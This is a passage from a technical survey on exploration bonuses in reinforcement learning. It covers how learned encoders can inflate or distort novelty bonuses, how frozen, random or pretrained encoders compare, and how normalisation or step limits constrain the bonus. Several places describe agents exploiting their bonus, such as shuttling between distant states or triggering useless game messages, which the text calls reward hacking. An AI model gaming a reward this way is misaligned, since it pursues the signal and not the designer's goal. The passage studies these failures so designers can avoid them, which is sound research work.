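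A recurrent network reads the online embeddings and the agent's past actions. From these and the actions that follow, it predicts the target embeddings of later observations, up to eight steps ahead in the Atari experiments. For a prediction p and a target embedding t, the loss is

‖ p/‖p‖ − t/‖t‖ ‖²

with a stop-gradient on t. This loss trains the online encoder and the predictor. Its value, added up over all the predictions made of one observation, is also the raw bonus for reaching that observation. The method then divides the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation and, by default, sets below-average bonuses to zero.

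The slow copy delays drift but doesn't prevent it. With α = 0.99, the target closes half the gap to a stationary online encoder in about 69 updates. If the online embeddings grew tenfold over a million updates, the target embeddings would grow almost in step with them. Computing RIDE's distance with a slow copy would therefore make the bonus rise more smoothly, but it would eventually rise about as much. BYOL-Explore avoids this problem by dividing p and t by their own lengths, so multiplying either by ten leaves the loss unchanged.

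By default, BYOL-Explore also shares its encoder and recurrent layer with the policy, and trains them on both the reinforcement learning loss and the prediction loss. RIDE rules out this arrangement, but here it did better than separation. Guo and colleagues tested both versions on ten hard-exploration Atari games, with three seeds. They expressed each game's score as a percentage of human performance, capped it at 100 and averaged across games. The shared version averaged 93.62, the separate one 80.83, and an agent without any bonus 63.38. The shared version scored higher in nine of the ten games, but most of the difference in the average comes from Pitfall, where it scored 25,176 points and the separate version scored 0.

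So a shared representation does not always ruin a bonus. The result is weaker evidence about RIDE, because BYOL-Explore's bonus cannot grow with the size of the embeddings, and training the encoder reduces the prediction error. Sharing also helps the policy directly, because the prediction loss can train its features even when the agent has found no reward. This benefit might outweigh some damage to the bonus, and the two effects can't be separated using the scores. The scores are also the highest reached at any point in training, so they would not drop if the bonus went wrong later.

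Guo and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight 3D tasks with sparse rewards, because separate networks need twice the memory.

One experiment kept the target encoder fixed at its random initial weights. The average Atari score fell to 6.81, far below that of the agent with no bonus, and the DM-HARD-8 score fell from 69.87 to 19.85. Freezing the target removes one source of drift, but the bonus in this method depends on features that the target picks up from the online encoder.

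### The MiniHack ablation

Raileanu and Rocktäschel published no figures for their trial of a shared representation. Henaff and colleagues compared several encoders for E3B's elliptical bonus, including one tied to the policy. They used 16 MiniHack tasks with sparse rewards. Nine are about navigation, such as finding a way through a labyrinth or across rivers of lava, and seven require a skill, such as picking up a wand and using it. Each agent trained for 50 million steps. The ablation has four arms:

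- The full method uses a separate encoder trained by inverse dynamics and starts a new matrix C in every episode.
- The tied version gives φ the policy's own weights, without the last layer, which produces the action probabilities.
- The random version freezes φ at its initial weights.
- The non-episodic version lets C accumulate over the agent's whole lifetime.

The last three all did significantly worse than the full method. The paper plots these results as bars with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't give the numerical scores. Its main comparison on the same tasks used five seeds. The separate encoder has the same architecture as the policy's, so the tied version mainly changes how φ learns, not its size.

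These results are a clear enough reason not to compute an elliptical bonus from the policy's features in tasks like these. But inflating embeddings may not be why the tied version fails, because the random version also failed, and its frozen encoder cannot inflate. Raileanu and Rocktäschel likewise found that RIDE solved none of their tasks when they computed its distance from raw observations, which cannot inflate either, so poor features are enough to ruin a bonus even without inflation.

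The policy's features are likely to be a poor basis for the bonus. Before the agent finds any task reward, it learns mainly from the bonus and from a loss term that keeps its actions random. The network can satisfy that term while ignoring its input. The bonus provides more to learn from, but the tied version computes it from the same features, so the agent gets no bonus for discovering a distinction those features miss. Even a successful policy can discard much of its input. For example, it can treat two rooms as identical if they call for the same actions and have the same expected return, but an exploration bonus needs to distinguish them.

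E3B's reward normalisation is another reason for doubt, because on MiniHack the full method divides the bonus by a running standard deviation. If the tied version did the same, a uniform rise in all bonuses would have had little lasting effect.

Normalisation does not rule out inflation, because growing embeddings also change which states the elliptical bonus favours. Suppose an episode already contains four states with the same embedding, of length 1, and λ is 0.1, as in the experiments. Another state with that embedding earns a bonus of 1/4.1, or about 0.24. A state whose embedding differs only by a perpendicular component of length 0.1 earns about 0.34. If every embedding is multiplied by ten, the repeated state earns 0.25 and the slightly different one earns 10.25. The ratio between the two bonuses rises from 1.4 to 41, which gives the agent a strong reason to seek out tiny differences.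 Normalisation divides both bonuses by the same number, so it does not change this ratio.

The ablation therefore doesn't show whether the tied features lost too much information or the distances between them stopped being meaningful. Another arm that froze a trained policy's encoder and used it to compute the bonus for a new agent would help. If that agent also failed, inflation during its training could not be the reason.

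The non-episodic arm shows that a separate encoder doesn't fix every bonus, since nothing in its description suggests that the inverse dynamics encoder was removed. MiniHack generates a new level for each episode, so a record kept across all episodes can make an unexplored level look familiar. Encoder drift may also have contributed. If the code adds each embedding to C once and never recomputes it, C mixes embeddings from many versions of the encoder. Resetting C every episode avoids most of this mixing.

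### What an inverse dynamics encoder can leave out

Giving the bonus a separate encoder determines which losses train φ, but those losses may still produce a poor measure of novelty. In a corridor with 300 positions and two actions, left and right, the encoder could map the positions in turn to the three corners of a triangle, so that positions 1, 4, 7 and so on share a corner. A step to the right then always goes clockwise around the triangle, and a step to the left always goes anticlockwise. RIDE's inverse model can therefore infer every action, and its forward model can predict every next embedding without error, even though the 300 positions share only three embeddings.

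An elliptical bonus would soon give almost no reward for new positions in this corridor. If the triangle is centred on the origin, with its corners at distance 1, and λ is 0.1, the first state earns 10. After 200 steps to the right, the next position would earn about 0.01, although the agent has never visited it. RIDE's bonus would still favour new positions, but only because it divides the distance by a visit count, since the distance would be the same for every step.

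A real network may not find such an economical solution, but Chuck, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains*, suspect that something similar happened when they used RIDE as a baseline. They ran it on the video game Breakout and on a task where a robot arm pushes a block, and gave the agent lists of object properties instead of images. RIDE performed about as well as the same kind of algorithm without a bonus. The mean scores were 92.5 and 85.6 in Breakout, each with a standard deviation of about 8, and −31 and −30 on the pushing task, where an agent that never touches the block gets −30. They searched over several orders of magnitude for the bonus's weight, and the best weight was the one that harmed performance least.

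Chuck and colleagues speculate that the representation quickly came to hold only the information needed to recover the action. In Breakout, the paddle's movement is enough for that, while the hundred or so blocks seldom change and have little to do with the latest action. They think an encoder that works on images keeps more information because its convolutional layers tend to preserve it. They report no measurement of what φ contained that would confirm this explanation.

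Part of their explanation is that the agent loses its motivation as the forward model's error becomes small. That would happen with ICM, but RIDE's formula does not use that error. With an encoder that represented only the paddle, RIDE would keep rewarding paddle movements, whatever happened to the ball and the blocks.

An inverse dynamics encoder can also keep too much information. MiniHack's skill tasks originally offer 78 actions, many of which do nothing except produce a message. For example, if the agent tries to pay a shopkeeper who isn't there, the game displays a message that there is no shopkeeper. Henaff and colleagues saw E3B agents perform many such actions without affecting the game. They hypothesize that φ retains the messages because a message helps identify the action that caused it. Each new message then looks like a new state and earns a bonus.

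None of the methods, including E3B, could solve the skill tasks with all 78 actions, so the researchers removed the actions that weren't useful. The ablation used these restricted tasks. This is reward hacking, and it happened with a fully separate encoder, but it isn't inflation because the bonus here comes from what the agent does.

### Scale can still drift

The dynamics losses can also change the size of the embeddings without any influence from the policy. Measurements in the RIDE paper suggest that these losses constrain the size only loosely. After training, the average bonus for opening a door was 0.0490 in the seven-room mazes, 0.0116 in larger twelve-room mazes, and 0.0005 in a maze with locked doors and hidden keys. The corresponding bonuses from random network distillation, whose target network is frozen, stayed between 0.0032 and 0.0041.

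These are averages from trained agents in different environments, so they don't show drift within a run, and the environments may account for part of the difference. Still, RIDE's bonus for the same kind of action varied almost a hundredfold, so a value of ω that suits one task may be far too large or too small for another.

In Henaff and colleagues' Doom experiments, the performance of RIDE and ICM was quite sensitive to the weights on the forward and inverse losses. For E3B, they chose a bonus weight of 1 on MiniHack, where they normalised the bonus, and 0.000003 on Doom, where they did not.

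Ray's curiosity module keeps its feature network separate from the policy but has no built-in normalisation. It multiplies the prediction error by a constant (1 by default) and adds the result to the reward, so growth in the feature network's outputs can raise the reward until the forward model adapts.

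## Using a frozen, random or pretrained encoder

Freezing the bonus encoder φ from the start of the run prevents all drift in the embeddings. The distance between any two states' embeddings then stays constant throughout the run. No trained weight affects this distance, so the part of the gradient that would change the reward function is zero, and neither the policy loss nor a dynamics loss can enlarge the embeddings. RIDE's bonus can then rise only if the agent changes its behavior.

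### What has to stay fixed

This guarantee holds only if the whole path from observation to embedding is fixed, and freezing the weights may not be enough. RND, for example, normalises each input by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. If those statistics keep updating, the frozen network receives different inputs for the same state. On the line with three positions, a fall in the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 would double a distance bonus for every step. Burda and colleagues avoided this in their large-scale study by computing the statistics once, from 10,000 steps of random behaviour. In some experiments, though, they added batch normalisation to the encoder. This rescales features using the current batch, so a state's embedding depended on the other states in the batch.

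*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies a fixed random encoder to the policy's features instead of to pixels. If those features train with the policy, the distances can still grow even though the encoder is fixed. The method divides the bonus by a running measure of its size, which would correct for uniform growth but not uneven growth.

### What the policy can still exploit

A fixed encoder may place states far apart for reasons unrelated to exploration, and the policy can learn to seek out those states. If the three positions on the line have the embeddings 0, 1 and 4, the agent has an incentive from the first episode to move back and forth between the last two, whose embeddings are 3 apart. This incentive persists because the encoder is not updated during training.

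Burda and colleagues reported similar behaviour in the RND paper. They rewarded one agent with the error of a forward dynamics model that predicted the outputs of a frozen random network. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level, this agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game randomly repeated some of the agent's actions, so near a boundary the model could not predict which room would come next. The agent's mean score was 400, against 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

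The policy can also exploit the formula that turns embeddings into a bonus. *Rewarding Episodic Visitation Discrepancy for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a frozen random encoder and rewards states that are far from those of the previous episode. Its first formula divides that distance by the distance to neighbours in the current episode. Yuan, Li and colleagues point out that an agent could increase its bonus by lingering in a small area, because the distance to its neighbours would then be very small. Their final version multiplies the bonus by a factor that shrinks when an episode's embeddings lie close together.

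### Random encoders with nearest-neighbour distances

RE3, Seo and colleagues' method, embeds states with a random encoder and rewards each state according to the distance between its embedding and the third-nearest one in memory. Because the encoder never changes, RE3 can embed each state once, store the result and compare new states with every stored embedding. In a task with a simulated one-legged robot, the same kind of bonus with an inverse dynamics encoder needed about twice as much computation.

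Seo and colleagues hypothesize that an untrained network is useful here because its convolutional architecture is enough to give similar images similar embeddings. On the one-legged robot, they found that a state's nearest neighbours under the random encoder resembled those found using the true state.

Seo and colleagues also tried the same bonus with an encoder trained by contrastive learning, one trained by inverse dynamics, and a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Over five runs per task, the agents with the random encoder generally learned fastest. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the stability of fixed representations, but the ImageNet encoder was also fixed and did worse than the random one. The result therefore supports using random encoders in these tasks more than it supports that explanation. Freezing one of the trained encoders partway through a run would have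 tested stability more directly. The logarithm in RE3's bonus also limits how much inflation could have harmed the agents with trained encoders.

They trained agents on the bonus alone and estimated how widely the robot's true physical states were spread. This is their most relevant measurement because it doesn't depend on any encoder. Over three runs, the spread was greater with the random encoder than with either trained encoder, so the random encoder improved exploration here, not just the bonus.

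Random encoders remain in use. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (Park and Lee, 2026) builds on RE3 with a method called ENTINEX, which rewards the agent for being at the edge of what it has explored. At this edge, a few actions lead to much more novel states than the others. ENTINEX converts the predicted novelty of each action into a probability and gives a larger reward when the probabilities concentrate on a few actions. In a simulated walking task with a sparse reward, it reached an average return of 705.7, while RE3, RND and ICM failed to learn effectively. Measuring novelty with RND instead of RE3 gave slightly worse results. Although the encoder is frozen, the bonus is not completely stable, because ENTINEX uses a trained dynamics model to predict where each action leads, and that model's errors affect the reward.

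Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, use an even simpler encoder to explore Game Boy games. It divides the screen into 360 patches and maps each patch to two numbers with a fixed random matrix. The bonus is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the new embedding and any stored one. (They first tried plain distances, but the reward varied too much and the policies converged poorly.)

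With this encoder, a new line of dialogue produces only a small bonus because it changes only a small part of the screen. Suppose the text changes 18 of the 360 patches, all patches have embeddings of equal length, and the changed patches are unrelated to the old ones. The bonus is then 18/360, or 0.05, while a completely different screen would produce about 1. Dialogue often explains how the game works, so Ashok and colleagues added a separate reward for text that the agent had not seen before.

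A language model then turned the agent's most surprising moments into written advice for playing the games. With this advice, average task completion rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%, though it rose a lot in some games and fell in others. These results reflect the whole procedure, so they provide little evidence about the encoder.

### RND's fixed target and trained predictor

In RND, the target is frozen, so it cannot raise the bonus, and training the predictor normally lowers it. The bonus could still rise in places the agent has not visited for a while if the predictor forgets what it learned there. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (Saade, Kapturowski et al., 2023) lists such forgetting as a weakness of bonuses that rely on a trained network to record what the agent has seen.

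In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four reasons why prediction error may be high: too little data, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that cannot represent the correct answer, and training that fails to find the best model. Only a lack of data indicates novelty. RND avoids the randomness because its target always gives the same output for the same observation. It also avoids the problem of an inadequate model because the designer can give the predictor an architecture that can match the target.

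Input scale matters more when the weights are frozen, because the network cannot adapt to it. Without normalisation, the target's outputs may hardly vary and carry little information about the observation.

RND raised the mean score in Montezuma's Revenge from 2,497 to 8,152, above the human average of 4,753. It also raised the score in Private Eye from 105 to 8,666 and in Venture from 0 to 1,859. It made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! the agent found no positive reward with or without it. Once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. If so, the bonus measured rarity correctly but rewarded behaviour of little use.

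The more common complaint about RND is that its bonus becomes too small, rather than inflated. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes how the bonus disappears as the predictor learns to generalise, and adds that the method needs a well-initialised target. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by sampling the target's outputs from a normal distribution.

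### Pretrained foundation models

An encoder trained on other data can be both fixed and informative. FoMoRL (2022) keeps RIDE's formula but replaces the learned encoder with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. A frozen language model can play the same role for text. *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models* (Andres and Del Ser, 2024) compares FoMoRL with RIDE in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. The table gives the number of steps, in millions, that each agent needed to learn the best policy when the bonus encoder could see the whole grid.

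| Task | RIDE, learned encoder | FoMoRL, frozen CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom-N7-S4 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| MultiRoom-N7-S8 | Not learned | 2.80 |
| MultiRoom-N12-S10 | Not learned | 4.06 |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 2.07 | 5.13 |
| KeyCorridorS4R3 | 7.92 | 8.15 |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlh | 29.02 | 16.53 |

CLIP did better in the rooms and the obstructed maze, and RIDE's learned encoder did better in the corridors with keys. Andres and Del Ser suggest that the variety of objects in the corridors helped RIDE learn a good representation, while CLIP could not adapt to them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the encoder, because CLIP received images and RIDE's encoder received a symbolic description of the grid.

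The ranking also depended on how much of the grid the encoders received as input. When both received only the agent's limited view, CLIP lost its advantage in the MultiRoom tasks. FoMoRL needed 4.03 million steps in the smallest task, against 1.53 million for RIDE, and neither method learned the two larger ones. In the corridors with keys, FoMoRL moved ahead with the limited view. It needed 5.29 million steps in KeyCorridorS3R3, against 6.82 million for RIDE. It also learned KeyCorridorS4R3 in 17.06 million steps, while RIDE did not learn it. FoMoRL stayed ahead in the obstructed maze, with 19.92 million steps against 39.03 million.

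FoMoRL relies on the visit count too. Without it, the smallest MultiRoom task took 14.92 million steps instead of 0.58 million, even with the full grid. We would expect this slowdown if the agent kept returning to pairs of states that CLIP separates widely, but Andres and Del Ser don't report its behavior.

Research on policies provides further evidence that pretrained features may lack information an agent needs. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) compared frozen image encoders as inputs to a policy. At the mildest level of visual change, the agent succeeded 72% of the time with DINOv2, but at most 47% with I-JEPA and at most 35% with MAE. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), freezing DINOv2 instead of fine-tuning it reduced a robot policy's success rate from 97.0% to 77.2%. The frozen features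 also retained much less detail relevant to the robot's actions. Neither experiment involved an exploration bonus, but a bonus based on distances between embeddings would also miss any detail the embeddings leave out.

### The 2018 comparison of feature spaces

The first large comparison of fixed and learned encoders is that of Burda and colleagues in 2018. They trained agents on the error of a forward dynamics model, with no game score and no signal that an episode had ended. No choice of features clearly meets all three of their criteria, which are compactness (few dimensions and no irrelevant detail), sufficiency (nothing important left out) and stability:

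| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen random network | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No |

Pixels worked badly in every environment, so stability alone was not enough. The autoencoder did no better than random or inverse dynamics features and was somewhat unstable, so Burda and colleagues compared only the other two across 48 Atari games. Agents with inverse dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse dynamics features scored higher than random features in 55% of the games, which is close to an even split. Game score is an imperfect measure of exploration because exploring does not earn points in every game.

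A clearer difference appeared when agents moved to new levels of Super Mario Bros. With either kind of feature, agents trained on one daytime level transferred well to another. When the new level was set at night, with different colours, only the agent with inverse dynamics features benefited from its earlier training. Burda and colleagues expected learned features to become more important in more complex environments.

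### Later evidence for learned encoders

Atari results since then have not settled the matter, because the methods compared differ in their formulas as well as their encoders. Yuan and colleagues found that their own method, which uses a random encoder, came first in all six games they compared. RE3 came second in four and RIDE in two.

The case for learned encoders is stronger when much of the observation is irrelevant. Saade and colleagues developed RECODE, which groups embeddings into clusters, counts visits to each cluster, and gives a large bonus to states near clusters with low counts. With an encoder trained by inverse dynamics, RECODE was the first agent to reach Pitfall!'s end screen. RND alone could not solve the game. Saade and colleagues attribute RND's failure to the many things on screen that the agent cannot control, which RND does not filter out because it has no learned encoder.

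In a further test, an image of fresh white noise was attached to every frame of Montezuma's Revenge. RECODE's average score stayed about the same, though it varied more between runs. The score of Never Give Up, which uses the same encoder but relies on RND for novelty across episodes, fell sharply. The argument that RND avoids the noisy-TV problem is therefore incomplete. RND's target network produces a fixed output for each observation, but every noise image is new, so the predictor has never learned the matching output. If every state looks new as a result, the bonus no longer guides exploration.

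Saade and colleagues also improved the encoder, because predicting a single action may only require detecting how one object has shifted. Their alternative, CASM (Coupled Action-State Masking), trains on longer sequences and hides either the embedding or the action at each step. A transformer reconstructs the missing embeddings from the context, and a classifier uses them to predict the action. This is meant to make the encoder represent more of the surroundings. On DM-HARD-8, the set of 3D tasks with sparse rewards, CASM improved both RECODE and Never Give Up. Averaged over three seeds, RECODE with CASM beat the human baseline in six of the eight tasks.

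The main comparisons don't include RECODE with a frozen encoder, so they don't show how much of its success came from learning the features. Henaff and colleagues tested the effect of learned features more directly in a MiniHack ablation, where a random encoder did significantly worse than an inverse dynamics encoder with the same bonus.

RECODE also illustrates a drawback of changing the encoder during training. Its memory spans thousands of episodes, so a cluster may have a high count from an old version of the encoder but lie where the current encoder no longer places any state. RECODE therefore reduces all counts slightly at every step, so that these outdated clusters are eventually replaced by new ones. It also measures distances relative to their recent average, so uniform growth in the embeddings has little lasting effect.

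*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for learning the encoder. Its method trains representations to identify which future states follow from a given state and action, and rewards the agent where this is hard. Noise drawn afresh at every step doesn't help with this task, so it shouldn't affect the reward. But the reward is also higher where the representations lack information needed for the task, so a badly trained encoder can itself produce a spurious bonus.

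### Choosing between stability and relevance

A random encoder is a good first choice when the scene is simple and most visible changes result from the agent's own movement, as with simulated robots against a plain background and many Atari games. It is a poor choice when the observations contain noise, timers or moving objects that the agent can't control, or when small details matter. In those environments, an encoder trained by inverse dynamics is usually worth the risk of drift, and first-person 3D tasks may need one trained on longer sequences. A pretrained encoder makes the most sense when the agent's observations resemble the images it was trained on.

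With a fixed encoder, the designer can check before training whether distances between encoded states reflect differences that matter. The designer could compare pairs of states that differ in something important, such as whether a door is open, with pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the background colour. If the irrelevant pairs are farther apart, the policy may learn to seek those differences. The distances don't change during training, so one check is enough for the states it covers. With a learned encoder, the designer would have to repeat the check.

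Training an encoder first and then freezing it would make its features both stable and relevant, but the designer needs suitable data. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random mostly sees states near its starting point, so an encoder trained on that data may not generalise to the rest of the environment. A designer could alternate between collecting data with a frozen encoder and retraining it. The bonus could not inflate while the encoder was frozen, but each retraining could change all the distances at once. The code would have to recompute the stored embeddings and adjust the weight ω before the agent continued.

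## Limiting the size of the bonus and tying distances to the environment

An encoder's embeddings keep changing as long as it trains, but a designer can limit the effect on the bonus. Some methods control the scale of the bonus. Others tie the distance between two embeddings to a fact about the two states, such as the number of steps between them.

### Normalising the scale

The simplest way to control scale is to divide every embedding by its own length, as BYOL-Explore does before comparing predictions with targets. Multiplying all the embeddings by ten then doesn't change the bonus, and no two normalized embeddings can be more than 2 apart.

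Training can still change the angles between embeddings. Unit vectors separated by 6 degrees are about 0.1 apart, while two random unit vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular and so about 1.4 apart. If an encoder's embeddings all start in a narrow cone and training spreads them out, a distance bonus can rise more than tenfold although no embedding has grown. Training can also widen some angles more than others. If the three positions on the line sit at 0, 20 and 100 degrees on a circle, the agent earns 0.35 for a step between positions 0 and 1 and 1.29 for a step between positions 1 and 2, so it again has a reason to move back and forth between the last two.

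Never Give Up divides by a typical distance instead. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compare the current embedding with its nearest neighbours in the episode's memory and compute a similarity for each:

K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

Here d is the distance to the neighbour, d_m² is a running average of such squared distances, and ε is 0.001. The bonus is 1/(√ΣK + c), where c is also 0.001. They introduced d_m because typical distances differ from task to task, but it also corrects for drift within a run. A state with ten stored neighbours, all at the typical distance, earns a bonus of about 9.9. If every embedding doubles in length, d² and d_m² both quadruple once the average has caught up, and the bonus returns to about 9.9. But a state whose ten neighbours are all three times as far away as usual earns about 29, whether the agent's exploration or the encoder's training caused the extra distance.

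Other methods divide the finished bonus by its running standard deviation. This amounts to choosing ω automatically, so it leaves uneven spreading untouched.

Normalisation can also keep the bonus high when it should fall. If an agent stays in one room, the differences between its embeddings may all be small. The typical distance then shrinks too, so small differences within the room earn as large a bonus as new rooms did before.

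Never Give Up describes an agent that exploited a bonus even though the bonus was normalised and the encoder was fixed. The agent explored a new 21 × 21 maze in each episode, with no task reward, and at every step each piece of wall changed at random to one of five colours. With an encoder trained by inverse dynamics and the same normalised bonus, the agent learned to follow each branch as far as possible before backtracking. With the fixed random encoder, it learned to avoid the walls, because hitting one ended the episode, but it did not learn to explore the maze in this way. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that it could earn the bonus just by oscillating between two positions, because the changing colours made every embedding look new.

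Their full method multiplies the episode's bonus by a factor based on RND's prediction error, and they clip this factor to between 1 and 5. In early experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, training was unstable without a cap on this factor. Of the caps they compared, though, the loosest, 10, worked best in that game.

The full agent also limits the bonus's influence on the final behaviour by learning 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on the bonus, including one with a weight of zero. In Pong, an agent with a single policy and a fixed bonus weight scored −9.4, while the full agent's zero-weight policy scored 19.6. An inflated bonus would not enter that policy's reward, although it could still affect the layers that the policies share.

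### RIDE's visit count

Raileanu and Rocktäschel divide RIDE's distance by √N(s′) to stop the agent from shuttling between states whose embeddings are far apart, and a calculation shows how much protection this gives. In their twelve-room maze, an episode lasts at most 240 steps. An agent that reached a new state at every step, each one unit from the last, would earn 240. Without the count, shuttling between two states a distance D apart would earn 240·D, so it would pay better whenever D was greater than 1. With the count, the agent visits each of the two states about 120 times and earns

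2D·(1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√120) ≈ 41·D

Shuttling then pays better only if D is greater than about 5.9.

The ablation in the RIDE paper fits this calculation. The agent without the count, which ended up shuttling between two states in that maze, could still solve easier tasks, but it needed more experience than the full method. It sometimes escaped the cycle because the training loss included a term that favoured random actions, and these could lead it to some task reward. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel also removed that term, the agent either settled on a poor policy or failed completely. An agent whose bonus used only the count solved none of the tasks.

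Henaff and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on counts. When they removed the count from RIDE, NovelD and AGAC, none of the three methods learned the MiniGrid task over five seeds.

The count does not prevent inflation, because it does not depend on φ. If every embedding doubles in length, the exploring agent earns 480 instead of 240, and the shuttling agent earns 82·D instead of 41·D. Uneven growth can also undo the protection against shuttling. If most steps cover one unit and training moves two particular states from 3 units apart to 6, shuttling between them earns more than exploring.

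The division also works only if states repeat, which they never do in MiniHack. A designer can count some part of the observation instead, but the right part depends on the task. When Henaff and colleagues made NovelD count the agent's positions, it solved a task with several rooms but failed one called Freeze. When it counted the game's text messages instead, it solved Freeze but failed the task with several rooms.

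### The elliptical bonus and its ridge term

E3B's elliptical bonus, φ(s)ᵀC⁻¹φ(s), replaces the count with a matrix C built from the episode's earlier embeddings. C includes a small ridge term, λI, which determines how the bonus changes with the scale of the embeddings.

Suppose first that λ is zero and the earlier embeddings already span the whole space, so that C has an inverse. If training multiplies every embedding by an invertible matrix A, then C becomes ACAᵀ, and the new bonus is

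(Aφ)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Aφ) = φᵀC⁻¹φ

The bonus does not change. This protects better than normalisation does, because it holds even when A stretches some directions more than others. But it doesn't protect against changes that move individual states. On the line, suppose φ(1) = 1 and the agent has visited only position 1, n times. If training moves φ(2) from 2 to 4, the bonus for position 2 rises from 4/n to 16/n.

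In practice, λ can't be zero. The embeddings of Henaff and colleagues typically have between 256 and 1,024 dimensions, and without λI, C would not be invertible until the episode had produced that many linearly independent embeddings. But λ makes the bonus depend on scale again, because doubling every embedding has the same effect as dividing λ by four. When an embedding is orthogonal to every earlier one, the bonus is ‖φ(s)‖²/λ. With λ = 0.1, this is 10 for an embedding of length 1 and 40 for one of length 2.

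E3B leaves the current state out of C when it computes the bonus. Including the current state would turn a bonus of b into b/(1 + b), which is always less than 1. The table shows both versions for an unseen direction, with λ = 0.1.

| Length of the embedding | Current state left out of C | Current state included in C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

E3B already computes 1 + b when it updates the inverse of C after each step, so capping the bonus would take only one more division.

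Capping the bonus keeps states in the same order but makes the bonus almost equal for all clearly new states. It weakens the preference for tiny differences but does not remove it. In the earlier example with four identical embeddings in the episode, the bonus for a slightly different state was 1.4 times the bonus for an exact repeat, and multiplying all embeddings by ten raised this ratio to 41. With the current state included in C, the ratio would rise from 1.3 to 4.6.

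### A limit on each step

Instead of capping the bonus, a designer can train the encoder so that distances between embeddings have a definite meaning. Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020), in *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, reward an agent for the average distance between its current embedding and the five nearest ones in its history. One of their losses pushes the embeddings of all states apart, which on its own would favour ever larger distances. Another loss penalises consecutive states that are too far apart:

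max(‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ − ℓ, 0)

where the limit ℓ is 0.5. If this loss is zero everywhere, two states n steps apart can have embeddings at most 0.5·n apart, because the distance between them cannot exceed the sum of the distances along the path. If the encoder gave the three positions on the line the embeddings 0, 1 and 4, the two steps would incur penalties of 0.5 and 2.5.

Tao and colleagues limit the size of each step rather than the overall size of the embeddings because embeddings confined to a region of fixed size would crowd together as the agent discovered more states. The bonus for a new state would then shrink just because the agent had already seen many others. This is also a reason against combining unit-length embeddings with a nearest-neighbour bonus in a large environment.

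The method also recomputes the bonuses stored in memory whenever the encoder is retrained, so the agent does not learn from a mix of bonuses on old and new scales.

In an open maze with 361 positions and no task reward, the agent visited every position in about 800 steps. This measures coverage directly, since it doesn't use the encoder. In a maze with a key and a door, the agent reached the goal in 525 steps on average, compared with 938 for RND and 659 for a count-based bonus. With only five trials each, the difference from the count-based bonus could easily be due to chance.

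Tao and colleagues also removed the limit on each step and ran the open maze again. Results varied more, and exploration became less effective the further ahead the agent planned. They think larger errors in the forward model were probably the cause. The experiment is evidence that the limit helps planning, but they didn't report whether the bonus grew without it.

The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Between steps in the environment, the agent trains its networks over many iterations, aiming to bring the forward model's predictions within about 0.04 of the true embeddings. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow and that the method is sensitive to its settings, because the losses have to balance. The limit is also enforced only by a penalty, which a strong enough spreading loss can outweigh.

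### Distance in the state and distance in steps

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD) requires the distance between two states' embeddings to be no greater than the distance between the states themselves: ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. Park and colleagues enforce this with spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights so that the layer cannot stretch distances. Once the distance between embeddings reaches this limit, the agent can increase its bonus only by changing its state more.

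The argument for this constraint also shows a drawback of ignoring scale altogether. Many earlier skill discovery methods maximise mutual information, which here measures how much the states reveal about the skill the agent is carrying out. Rescaling the states doesn't change mutual information, so an agent can maximise it with tiny movements, as long as each skill produces a different one. A simulated robot called Ant learned to hold various postures without going anywhere when trained with DIAYN, one of these earlier methods, but learned to travel when trained with LSD.

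However, the raw distance ‖x − y‖ depends on how the designer describes the state. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres lets embeddings be a hundred times farther apart. With images, switching on a light can change nearly every pixel, while walking into a similar room may change few.

*METRA* uses the number of steps between states instead, which does not depend on how the states are described. It trains the policy π and the encoder φ together to maximise

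E[ Σ (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz ], subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for all states one step apart

where z is the skill vector. As in the method of Tao and colleagues, adding up the steps along the shortest path gives a limit for any pair of states. A room fifty steps away can have an embedding up to 50 units away, but flicking a light switch can move the embedding by at most 1.

The training code turns the constraint into a penalty. It updates φ by gradient ascent on

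(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz + κ·min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²)

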